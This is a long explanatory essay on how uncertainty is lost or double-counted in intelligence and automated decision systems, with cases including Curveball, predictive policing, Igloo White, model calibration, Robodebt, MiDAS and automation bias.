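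Increasingly senior officials repeated the claim. President Bush used it in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and other world leaders repeated it too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the commission and the Senate intelligence committee both traced Powell's claim mainly to Curveball, whose information the CIA had received indirectly. A listener who treated the president, Powell and a foreign prime minister as three separate sources would have counted Curveball three times.

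Double counting is only part of the explanation. The agencies' own experts mostly knew where the reports came from, and the commission put much of the blame on poor checking and on analysts' readiness to believe what fitted their expectations. Analysts discounted signs of trouble that had appeared well before October 2002. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials punished colleagues who showed that Curveball had lied, and that the officials did not admit the error until May 2004. The failures also went beyond Curveball. The commission, quoted by the Arms Control Association, found that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Still, an accurate count of sources would have shown that the claim about the laboratories rested on one unverified man, which might have justified saying that Iraq "could have" them but not that it "has" them.

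### Combining estimates of unknown origin

If every report included its origin, software could count origins instead of documents. But often nobody knows the origin, or how much of their evidence two estimates share. Engineers have a cautious method for combining estimates in such cases, called *covariance intersection*.

It applies to estimates of a quantity, such as a ship's position. For independent estimates, the ordinary method adds up their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

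1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the variances of the two estimates, *P* is the variance of the combined estimate, and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. In two or three dimensions, the variances become covariance matrices. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends choosing the weight that minimizes some overall measure of the combined uncertainty. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), the method guarantees that if *P*₁ and *P*₂ don't understate the errors in the two estimates, *P* won't understate the error in the combined one, whatever the correlation between the two estimates.

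Covariance intersection can lose precision. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them gives a variance of 1/2. Covariance intersection gives 1 for any choice of weight, so the second estimate does not reduce the variance. This is correct if the second estimate is a copy of the first, but it wastes half the information if the two are independent.

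Covariance intersection works better when the estimates are accurate in different respects. Suppose one radar has a typical error of 1 metre east to west and 10 metres north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 1.4 metres in both directions, whereas the rule for independent estimates gives 1 metre. The extra 40 centimetres are a small drawback if the radars might share a fault. But *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the method produces a far larger uncertainty than necessary, and proposes an alternative designed for the worst possible correlation.

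A similar calculation for the three warehouse informants would give each report a weight of one third. The combined likelihood ratio would then be 10 instead of 1,000, and the probability would be 9 per cent. The guarantee does not apply to this version, but 9 per cent is correct if the reports are copies. If they are independent, it is far too low, because the evidence would justify 91 per cent. Under this rule, a fourth report of the same strength would not change the figure, but learning that the three informants had not spoken to each other could raise it to 91 per cent.

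None of this would have helped with Curveball. The guarantee depends on inputs that do not understate their own error, and his reports did.

### Linking records to people

Before software can combine evidence about a person or place, it has to link the records that seem to be about that person or place, a step called *entity resolution*. Typically the software compares names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers, scores how well each pair of records agrees, and links the pairs that score above a threshold. A match on a rare surname raises the score more than a match on a common one.

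Two people can share both a name and a date of birth by coincidence. If 1,000 people share a common name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years, roughly 23 pairs of them will share a full date of birth, because they form 499,500 pairs and there are about 21,900 possible dates.

When the software links the wrong records, it attributes one person's history to another. If it merges the records of two men called Daniel Reyes, a weapons conviction that belongs to the first becomes evidence against the second. The likelihood ratio for the conviction may be accurate, but the conviction is somebody else's. Errors also tend to spread. If the software links record A to record B because of a phone number, and B to C because of an address, it may put A and C in the same file although they have nothing in common. Even if only 1 per cent of links are wrong, about 18 per cent of files with 20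 links will contain at least one wrong link, assuming the errors are independent.

Failing to link records about the same source causes double counting. If one office spells an informant's name Yusuf and another spells it Yousef, the system may list him as two people, and his two reports of the same rumour then look like independent confirmation.

In European passenger screening, staff rejected the alerts for about five in six flagged passengers in 2018. This is only a rough guide to how often links are wrong, because the figure includes passengers flagged by risk criteria and covers only alerts, most of which can be wrong even if nearly all links are right. An agency can estimate its own error rate by having staff check a random sample of links against identity documents. It needs a separate sample for the links that lead to action.

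### What fusion centres produced

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set up "fusion centers" so that federal, state and local agencies could share what they knew about terrorism. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a two-year inquiry into them. FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reports that the subcommittee reviewed more than a year of the centres' output and found no evidence that they had uncovered a terrorist threat or stopped a plot. Much of the reporting was "irrelevant, useless or inappropriate", and many centres had produced no reports.

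Some of the centres' "intelligence" came from old news releases or media reports. An official who had read a story in a newspaper could have seen it again under a government heading and mistaken it for a second source. The inquiry did not count how often that happened, so its findings don't show how much false confirmation resulted.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which received the reports, disputed the findings. Its officials had credited the centres with helping to uncover several plots, including a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). A centre might help with an investigation by phone without leaving a trace in the reports the subcommittee read. But an earlier internal assessment had found serious faults in the centres' ability to share information, and DHS at first told the subcommittee that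 no such assessment existed.

### How patrols shape crime records

A system can also count the same evidence repeatedly over time. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime, but by chance police records show 11 incidents in Northside and 10 in Southside. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds ten incidents wherever it goes. On the first day it goes to Northside, which brings the records to 21 and 10. The software therefore sends it to Northside again the next day. After ten days the records show 111 incidents in Northside and 10 in Southside.

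The officers recorded the hundred new incidents correctly, but these aren't evidence that Northside is worse, because the patrol would have found a hundred in Southside too. The patrol has gone to Northside every day because of the original difference of one incident, and each day's findings have seemed to confirm that choice.

Recording the patrols as well as the incidents would reveal the problem. Northside has ten incidents per patrol day, while Southside has no rate because nobody patrolled it. If the patrol had alternated between the two, the records would show 61 incidents in Northside and 60 in Southside.

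Real software is less crude. PredPol, a program used by the Los Angeles police and others, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of incidents in an area at time *t*:

rate = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where *μ* is the area's background rate, *tᵢ* is the time of each past incident, *θ* is how strongly an incident raises the rate, and *ω* is how fast the effect fades. The only data in the formula are past incidents. As Ensign and colleagues point out, the program therefore predicts where people will record crime, which may not be where most of it happens.

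In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave it historical police records and compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users built from public health data. When extra patrols led to more recorded incidents, the predictions moved far from the estimated drug crime, and the program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

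Ensign and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. The officer draws a ball at random to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if he finds an incident. The area with more records therefore gets more visits, but not all of them.

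If crime is equal in the two areas, the share of balls in each colour eventually settles at a level determined by chance. With 11 and 10 balls at the start, Northside's final share would average 52 per cent, with a typical deviation of 11 percentage points. These splits are much less lopsided than 111 to 10, but the records would almost never settle on the true, even split. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, in the long run all the visits go to the second area.

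If we ignore chance and start with ten balls of each colour, the second area would have twice as many balls as the first only after about 290,000 visits. That would take nearly 800 years at one visit a day, or about eight years at a hundred a day. When two areas differ this little, the eventual runaway matters much less than early luck or a rule that sends every patrol to whichever area is ahead.

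Calls from residents also weaken the loop, because people can report crime where there are no patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. The remaining distortion can be small. Under their formula, if reports and police discoveries carry equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, the area with 52 per cent of the crime ends up with 53 per cent of the visits.

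Residents probably come close to that for burglary, because victims have a reason to call the police. A drug sale has no victim who wants to report it. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, which is therefore close to the worst case, so their result shouldn't be read as a forecast for burglary patrols. Their benchmark is also debatable, since police who patrol for drug dealing may not be looking for the places where people use drugs. The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols reduced crime in Northside, officers would find less there and the loop would slow down.

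Both studies simulated the patrols, so neither shows how often such a loop occurs in real police forces. To find out, a force would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they found with the predictions. Those visits would also help correct the records. Ensign and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which changes the data fed into the program but not the program itself. In their model, this allows the predictions to reach the true crime rates.

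### Operation Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force ran a surveillance system, code-named Igloo White, that had much the same weakness. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam. By the dry season of 1970–71 there were more than 800 of these devices. A computer centre in Thailand used their signals to locate truck convoys, work out their speed and direct aircraft to them. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the system's cost at slightly over 2 billion dollars, including new bombs and changes to aircraft, plus about 200 million a year to run.

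The Air Force measured success largely by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. It claimed 20,926 between 10 October 1970 and 30 April 1971. At the end of that campaign, analysts at the computer centre estimated about 3,375 trucks were operating on the trail at any one time. On those figures, aircraft had hit the equivalent of the whole fleet six times in under seven months. General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the air force responsible for the campaign, later said the claims were at times twice the enemy's entire stock of trucks. Stricter criteria eventually removed about 1,500 from the total.

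Over four dry seasons the claims came to 46,000 trucks, although North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. There may well have been more hits than trucks without crews inventing any, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck and a crew could hit it again a month later. But Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded one of the units involved, insisted that his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned, and few such trucks would have driven again.

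The crews mostly judged their own strikes, at night and over jungle. AC-130 gunships accounted for 12,741 of the claims in the 1970–71 season, so the Air Force asked their crews to videotape the attacks. Specialists who studied the tapes could confirm at most half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy a truck. Some hits went unconfirmed because fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so an unconfirmed hit was not necessarily false. One officer called the totals "impossible to prove", but Fairbrother was sure his unit had destroyed every truck it claimed.

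Estimates of how much of the supplies got through varied even more widely. Just after the 1970–71 campaign, the Air Force reported that 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons that had entered Laos got through, and that the rest was destroyed or used up on the way. Momyer later estimated that about a quarter reached the troops. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two thirds of the cargo sent down the trail over the whole period arrived. George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, believed that bombing could stop perhaps 10 to 15 per cent.

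Events on the battlefield didn't settle whether the bombing had worked, because either a quiet spring or an invasion could be counted as a success. Momyer took the absence of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had worked. A Pentagon review group had pointed out that North Vietnam might have had plenty of supplies and simply be waiting for American troops to leave. After North Vietnam invaded in March 1972, Herman Gilster, a former Air Force analyst, suggested that it might have attacked because the bombing had left its stocks so low.

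Like the patrol in Northside, the sensors went where people already knew to look. Crews could place them only along known roads, and the trail had thousands of miles of hidden ones. The centre used recent truck activity to predict where traffic would appear next. According to a wartime Air Force report, available online as CHECO (2020), commanders relied increasingly on these predictions when they assigned aircraft. The centre had no activity data for roads without sensors, so it made no predictions about them, and aircraft usually didn't strike them. On roads with sensors, the North Vietnamese could play a recording of truck noise, which every microphone in earshot would pick up.

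The 1972 invasion used tanks, artillery and large amounts of supplies. An Air Force colonel told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic beforehand but had not revealed that the enemy was planning a full-scale attack. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, wanted to know how so much equipment had gone unnoticed. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, replied that much of it had probably come by roads that nobody knew about. He thought the error lay less in the sensors than in the assumption that they covered the whole road network.

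## How a score becomes a verdict

Like the Air Force's sensor system on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, software that scores people or addresses depends on an assumption about what its data cover. New cases have to resemble the ones its developers trained it on. If they don't, the score may be far too confident even before anyone uses it. Staff then compare the score with a threshold, attach a label and pass it on, and more of the doubt can disappear at each step.

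### Measuring a model's overconfidence

When a system is calibrated, 70 per cent of the claims it scores at 0.7 prove true. The usual measure of how far a real system falls short of this is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the most common one in deep learning. Researchers take predictions with known outcomes and sort them into bands by score. In each band they find the gap between the average score and the share that proved true. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions:

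ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |average score in band *k* − share true in band *k*|

where *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in band *k* and *N* the total. An ECE of 0.1 means that the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average.

An experiment in mathematics gives an extreme example. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers dropped 13 problems, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the wording was faulty. These are the results for the other 87:

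| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.51. On the model's own figures it should have solved about 54 problems, and it solved nine.

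The figures were still useful to a mathematician choosing where to start, but even a high figure was not a good reason to expect a proof. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, or 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems. It kept those with high estimates, so a problem was more likely to be kept if its estimate was too high. A decision system that shows staff only its top-scoring cases selects in the same way. The experiment also can't show whether the model is overconfident about problems it rates as hard, because the model listed none with a probability below 0.5.

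### Where the overconfidence comes from

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer, larger networks did not. It compared an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

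Guo and colleagues traced much of this overconfidence to how developers train networks. Training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still reduce the penalty by raising *p*. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99, for instance, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The network becomes more confident about new images too, although it still gets many of those wrong. In one training run, errors on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in networks with more layers, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

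Their simple remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, which developers choose so that the scores fit a batch of cases kept out of training. It worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets, but it depends on later cases coming from the same source as that batch.

Large language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, and some now do it fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.053, though one person isn't a representative sample. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.069, was underconfident on all four types of question. Newer models were not always better calibrated,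 since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent.

The difference between 0.067 and 0.51 has more to do with the tasks than with the models. One task was a quiz with four possible answers, and the other asked for new mathematics. A vendor who quotes a low ECE has shown that the model was calibrated on one set of questions, and an agency would need to test it separately on its own questions.

### Cases unlike the training data

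*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 programs that convert satellite or aerial images into a form that a simple classifier can use. On clear images, the classifiers were right about 84 per cent of the time, and the average ECE was below 0.04. When artificial cloud covered the whole image, accuracy fell to 15 per cent and the ECE rose to between 0.32 and 0.82. Nearly all of the programs became overconfident, because their confidence did not fall as far as their accuracy.

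Temperature scaling on clear images did not solve this. Lehmann and colleagues also found that passing the classifiers' least confident answers to a person missed many errors, because the classifiers were confident in those wrong answers too. Real clouds may have somewhat different effects from artificial ones, but other changes of data have caused errors of similar size. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), programs trained on photographs had an ECE above 0.55 when classifying sketches, and a new correction method often brought it below 0.15.

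A change in the base rate can ruin a model's calibration even if the images or records are as clear as before. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes five models for predicting kidney disease that separated sick from healthy patients perfectly on an internal test. After adjustment, their expected calibration error on that test was 0.000, but they were poorly calibrated on a different group of patients, of whom 23.7 per cent had the disease, compared with 62.5 per cent in the training data. The researchers meant this as a stress test, and the base rate was not the only difference, since the new records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs.

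Still, a different base rate could cause much of the error by itself, as it did for the Mill Lane score in the city where tenants move often. If a score of 0.8 is correct for a patient in the first group, the correct score for a patient in the second group with the same test results is only about 0.43.

Some changes do less damage. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), credit-risk models applied to a different period had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.07 and 0.08. Recalibration removed at least 64 per cent of that error, but it required knowing which of the new borrowers had failed to repay, which a lender would not have known when making the decisions.

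### The ELITE address score

Address scores like the one in the Mill Lane example need the same test. Palantir's ELITE tool (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) gives ICE officers such scores. The health department supplies addresses to the tool, and EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the department includes Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. 404 Media reported that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could live.

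Neither ICE nor Palantir appears to have published data comparing the scores with where people actually lived. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether a high score means that someone probably lives at an address or only that several databases list it. The databases may share a source, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Health programmes also don't collect addresses for use in arrests, and their records can be out of date because some people don't report a move until they next need care.

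ICE could run the comparison by checking who lives at a random sample of addresses from each score level. Arrest records would be a poor substitute, because officers who prefer high-scoring addresses learn little about the others, and because a person who is out when officers knock may still live at the address.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a calibrated score does not determine what to do. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting on a claim that is false, and *M* the cost of a miss, which is failing to act on one that is true. If the claim has probability *p*, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and not acting costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

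(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

and rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Each action needs its own threshold, because false alarms differ in cost. If leaving the man with the warrant free for another month does 2,000 dollars of harm, and showing an analyst the wrong address wastes 20 dollars of her time, the software should show her any address with a probability above 20 ÷ 2,020, or about 1 per cent. If raiding the wrong family does 20,000 dollars of harm, the threshold for a raid is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 per cent. At 0.7, Mill Lane justified an alert but not a raid. The agency's mistake was to use a threshold for alerts to decide which addresses counted as "confirmed". These thresholds also account only for acting or doing nothing, and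 here watching the flat for an afternoon, at a cost of 300 dollars, was better than either.

Anyone can use the rule in reverse to work out how bad a threshold implies one error is relative to the other. An agency that raids every address above 0.6 is treating leaving the man free for another month as two thirds as bad as raiding the wrong family. Its managers may never have chosen that ratio, and might reject it if asked.

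The rule works only if *p* is right. Suppose a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, and an overconfident model gives a score of 0.92 to claims of which only 60 per cent are true. The score is above the threshold of 0.9, so the agency acts. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, acting does an average of 0.4 × 9, or 3.6, units of harm per claim, whereas doing nothing would have done 0.6.

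Managers can also move a threshold for reasons unrelated to the consequences of errors. Suppose an agency has 100 addresses with a calibrated score of 0.9, 200 with 0.7 and 400 with 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, it labels 100 addresses "confirmed", and 90 of them are current. Headquarters then demands 700 visits a month. The agency can meet this demand only by lowering the threshold to 0.5, which makes all 700 addresses "confirmed". Of these, 430 are current (90 + 140 + 200). The share of wrong addresses rises from 10 to 39 per cent, and their number from 10 to 270.

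The officers who receive the list see the same label, "confirmed", as last month. If they learned from experience that "confirmed" addresses are nearly always right, that experience is now misleading. Israeli officers have described similar changes to the threshold of the army's Lavender targeting system. Printing the score next to the label would at least make the change visible, although people don't always use displayed confidence figures well.

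### Uncertainty absorption

The step from 0.5 to "confirmed" is an example of *uncertainty absorption*, which happens in every large organisation. James March and Herbert Simon (1993) gave it that name in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. In their definition, people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence.

The person who receives the inference can check whether it contradicts itself or other reports, but she can't examine the evidence behind it. She has to judge it mostly by how much she trusts the sender and what she knows of his biases. If she accepts it at all, she has to accept it more or less as it stands.

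March and Simon did not see this as a fault. An organisation whose members passed on all their raw evidence would get nothing done, and the person closest to the evidence is often the best judge of it. An organisation also sometimes needs an official figure that nobody questions for the time being. If the factory and the purchasing office each made their own sales forecast, purchasing might buy parts for 10,000 machines while the factory prepared to build 15,000.

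They expected absorption to be greater, and to happen earlier in the chain, when the information is complex and the organisation lacks good terms for it. A form that offers only "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" is an extreme example. They also saw that absorption gives power to whoever summarises the information, because colleagues base their decisions on that summary. In an agency that uses scoring software, some of that power belongs to whoever sets the threshold and chooses the labels, who may be a contractor the officers never meet.

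The damage grows when one inference rests on another. Suppose that four teams in a border agency work on a smuggling case:

1. The first team concludes that a phone number belongs to a known smuggler.
2. The second concludes that, if so, he controls a certain haulage firm.
3. The third concludes that, if both are true, the firm's truck due on Friday is carrying contraband.
4. The fourth concludes that, if all this is true, the contraband is weapons.

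Each conclusion is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all four are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

But each team reports its conclusion as a fact, and the next team starts from there. The fourth team believes its claim is 80 per cent likely because nobody has told it about the other three doubts. If it leaves out its own doubt as well, the officers at the border read only that the truck is carrying weapons. No team has exaggerated its own inference by more than 20 percentage points, yet the officers treat the whole chain of claims as certain when at least one of them is more likely than not to be wrong.

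The probability that the truck is carrying weapons could be higher than 41 per cent, because it might be carrying them even if a link is wrong. For instance, the smuggler might have nothing to do with the firm, but somebody else there might sell guns. The file contains no evidence for any such alternative. To be 80 per cent sure of all four links, the agency would need each one to be about 95 per cent likely.

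### The tanker truck in the Iraq estimate

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found chains of this kind in the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq and called the problem "layering". Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) defines layering as building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, without much new reporting. The committee accepted that analysts often have to do this, but objected when they did not carry the doubts about the earlier judgements into the new assessment.

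Its main example concerns chemical weapons. The estimate stated that Iraq had started making chemical agents again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it in the past year. Analysts based this largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. They based that judgement largely on another, that a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. The estimate did not make clear to readers how much of its conclusion about a growing weapons programme depended on the truck.

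The committee did not assign probabilities to these steps. If each of the three had a 50% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three were right would be one in eight. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

More broadly, the committee criticised the estimate for presenting what analysts thought as what they knew. Most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the Gulf War of 1991. Where the estimate acknowledged gaps, it tended to make the threat look larger by suggesting that Iraq was hiding even more than the analysts had found. It did not explain that they lacked the information to tell a hidden programme from a dormant one.

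The summary at the front left out still more of the doubt. John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, said in remarks broadcast by PBS that the agencies had been wrong to publish the key judgements without sufficient caveats. He said the full text covered the doubts and dissents in much more detail, though apparently not all readers had looked at it. The committee was more critical of the full text. Layering can't be the whole explanation, because the committee, like the presidential commission, also blamed analysts' readiness to believe what they expected.

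### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that doubt can disappear without any statistical model. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, usually a year. When the tax and welfare records didn't match and the person gave no further details, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

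Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 26,000 dollars in total, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The system divides 26,000 dollars by the year's 26 fortnights, gets 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and treats her as having concealed that amount in every fortnight she was on benefits.

Suppose the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100. If she had earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only 100. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and that she owes 5,850 dollars, when she actually owes nothing.

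For someone with a steady wage all year, the average is correct, so the mismatch between the records was a good reason to ask for payslips. Some people really had received too much, but the average alone couldn't show which ones. Previously, staff had looked into mismatches by hand and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to find payslips that might be several years old. If she didn't, the government treated the average as her actual income.

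Deanna Amato took the government to court in 2019 over a claimed debt of about 2,750 dollars. When officials recalculated it from her actual pay records, she owed 1.48 dollars. The government conceded that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the government had claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars in invalid debts from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million.

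Robodebt fits the definition of false operational certainty, but some officials had reason to doubt the debts while letters were still going out that presented the sums as settled. The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 against averaging, and it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme had no score that could have been made more cautious, and it would have been unlawful even if the averages had usually been close.

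The first Robodebt settlement was worth 1.8 billion dollars, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, and consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. Victims appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, and the government will pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at 548.5 million dollars, including legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered claims, according to the broadcaster SBS, so the average payment would be 3,800 dollars. The law firm in charge expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and, from mid-2028, to pay people who want an individual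 assessment.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. The software compared claims with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. Claimants who later sued said it spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with longer periods. Someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have hidden wages from March.

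The charge in Michigan was also more serious, because fraud requires that the person meant to deceive, whereas a wrong figure on a claim shows at most that the agency overpaid. According to a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, which took the claimants' account as true at that stage of the case, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take it from her wages and tax refunds.

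This shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant, who had to show that she hadn't lied, sometimes before she knew of the accusation. MiDAS in effect treated a missing reply as a confession, though it was weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 80 per cent of dishonest claimants and 70 per cent of honest ones didn't answer the questionnaire, because most people in both groups never saw it. A missing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 8/7. If one flagged claimant in ten was dishonest, a missing reply would raise the probability of fraud from 10 per cent to about 11.

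The agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings and reversed 93 per cent of a first batch of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement. By the end of the full review in 2017, it had reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 such cases, so the positive predictive value of an automated fraud finding was about 15 per cent. A reversal doesn't prove that a claimant was honest, because the agency may have lacked evidence of intent, but without that evidence it had no grounds for a penalty. In 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

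The review also covered 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of them, or nearly 10,000. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how many errors the staff caught.

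## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Michigan's records don't show whether the staff who worked on fraud findings would have made fewer mistakes without the software. Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can see how people respond to it.

*Automation bias* is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It causes two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, like the officer in Reno who believed a casino's face match over a driving licence. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the software did not flag it, as when a border guard waves a truck through because it raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people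 who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a less accurate human forecaster.

A reviewer can accept a wrong answer without being biased. Suppose she judges 70 cases in 100 correctly when working alone, the software judges 90 correctly, and she has no way to tell which ten it got wrong. Her best policy is to accept all its answers, including the ten errors. If she overrules the software whenever she disagrees with it, she shows algorithm aversion and her accuracy falls back to 70 in 100. She shows automation bias only if she could have caught some of the ten errors with reasonable effort and didn't check.

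### The 1999 flight experiment

Most later research starts from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Linda Skitka, a psychologist, described the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to stay on target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid worked properly for 88 events, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

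Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), even though they could have seen from the gauges or the map that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it, because they caught many more of the 88 events that it announced properly. They gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events where the aid worked, and about 52 fewer per 100 events where it failed. If it had failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, the gains and losses would have cancelled out, assuming the students behaved the same way.

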